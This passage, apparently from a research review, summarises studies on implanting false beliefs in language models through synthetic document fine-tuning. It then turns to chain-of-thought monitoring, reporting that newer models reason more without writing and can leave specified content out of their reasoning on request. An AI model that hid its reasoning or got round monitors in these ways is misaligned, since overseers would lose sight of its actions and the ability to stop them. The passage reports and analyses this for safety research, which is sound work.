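A difference that a probe can detect doesn't prove disbelief, because synthetic documents have other distinctive features, such as more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages contain. But the models also behaved inconsistently on the obvious errors. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text.

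As a side effect of the training, models sometimes brought up the implanted subject when answering distantly related questions. Mixing in web pages or starting every synthetic document with a special marker reduced this but didn't eliminate it. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false claim also became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

Other studies differ on how far the effects spread. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026), synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of a model's answers to directly related questions, but did not change its answers to loosely related ones or its behaviour in other tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views did affect results on a separate task that measured gender bias. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh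 (2026) report that a model trained on documents scored 77 per cent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40 per cent after an equivalent amount of training on instructions and answers. The effect of the documents also survived later fine-tuning better.

The first study doesn't isolate the effect of format, because its documents and conversations covered different subjects. Its tests also differ from Slocum and colleagues'. A claim about oven temperature directly determines what a baking program should do, but a fact about factory farming changes a model's behaviour only if the model also draws a conclusion about what matters. Documents can teach that conclusion too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, before the usual training on good behaviour.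 Models given identical training afterwards could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed.

### One model for many claims

Synthetic document fine-tuning normally needs a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They placed each training document after the claim it supported and computed the loss only on the document. They tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on claims not used in this training, and counted a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source.

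On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent with 100 training claims and 86 per cent with 10,000. Adding documents about the same claims helped much less. In a smaller experiment with 40 claims, the rate was 21 per cent with either one or ten documents per claim, 28 per cent with 100, and 32 per cent with 500. Training on more claims evidently did more to teach the model a general way of treating claims than training on more versions of each one.

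This set-up resembles the news experiments in which placing the news item before each training text stopped the model from storing it. That effect is useful here, because the model should adopt a claim only when the prompt contains it. At the learning rate the researchers chose, the trained model showed no extra belief in the training claims when the prompt didn't include them. At two higher rates it did, so putting a fact in the context doesn't always stop a model from storing it.

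On questions about consequences and on numerical estimates, the model scored close to models trained on a single claim, except on events after its original training data ends. It abandoned the claim more easily when challenged. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to discourage it from naming the prompt as its source, which raised some scores further. They warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, since the model may have stopped mentioning the prompt without believing the claim any more firmly. In early trials on simulated workplace scenarios, the method did not clearly outperform putting the same text in an ordinary prompt.

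### What written reasoning is worth to a monitor

A monitor checks what an AI system is doing and can stop it before it causes harm. Developers often use a second language model to review the first model's actions, its written reasoning or both. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the written reasoning did better than those that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in monitoring written reasoning, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers build models could make it less effective.

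The value of monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on how much the model can do without writing. The failures on two-hop questions seem reassuring, because a model that can't combine two learned facts silently has to write the first one where a monitor can read it, though Balesni and colleagues caution that failures in artificial set-ups can be spurious. Models can also use some trained-in facts without writing anything. GPT-3 acted on a single description without a written step, and a model needs none to recall a conclusion that its training text already states. Papers about a safety test usually explain what the test measures and what counts as passing, so a model trained on them may have little left to infer.

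Newer models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without written working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. But a mathematics problem puts the necessary details in the prompt, so the test measures silent calculation more than silent use of facts learned in training. The open models in Detkov and colleagues' tests did far worse with facts from memory than with facts in the prompt.

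OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Since pre-training reduces this loss, ordinary progress in pre-training should also improve unwritten reasoning. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

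Some changes to the architecture have the same effect. Looping, which helped small models combine facts without written steps, may be one of them. According to a press report that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design.

OpenAI also studied how well models can control the content of their written reasoning when instructed to. In an earlier study, it found that models were bad at this. Larger models were somewhat better, but control declined with more training after pre-training and with longer reasoning. In the newer study, it found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control, so later training evidently doesn't always make monitoring easier. According to 凤凰网, AISI similarly found in its tests that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content on request, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands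 of words. The tests used explicit instructions and don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

OpenAI describes both properties as imperfect proxies, but concludes that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable. Training may be able to reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*), which is how much reading the reasoning *C* reduces uncertainty about the output *Y*. They tried the extra stage on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through synthetic document fine-tuning, and all three improved. However, high mutual information doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is complete, because it would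 also be high for reasoning that stated the answer and left out the trained-in fact behind it.
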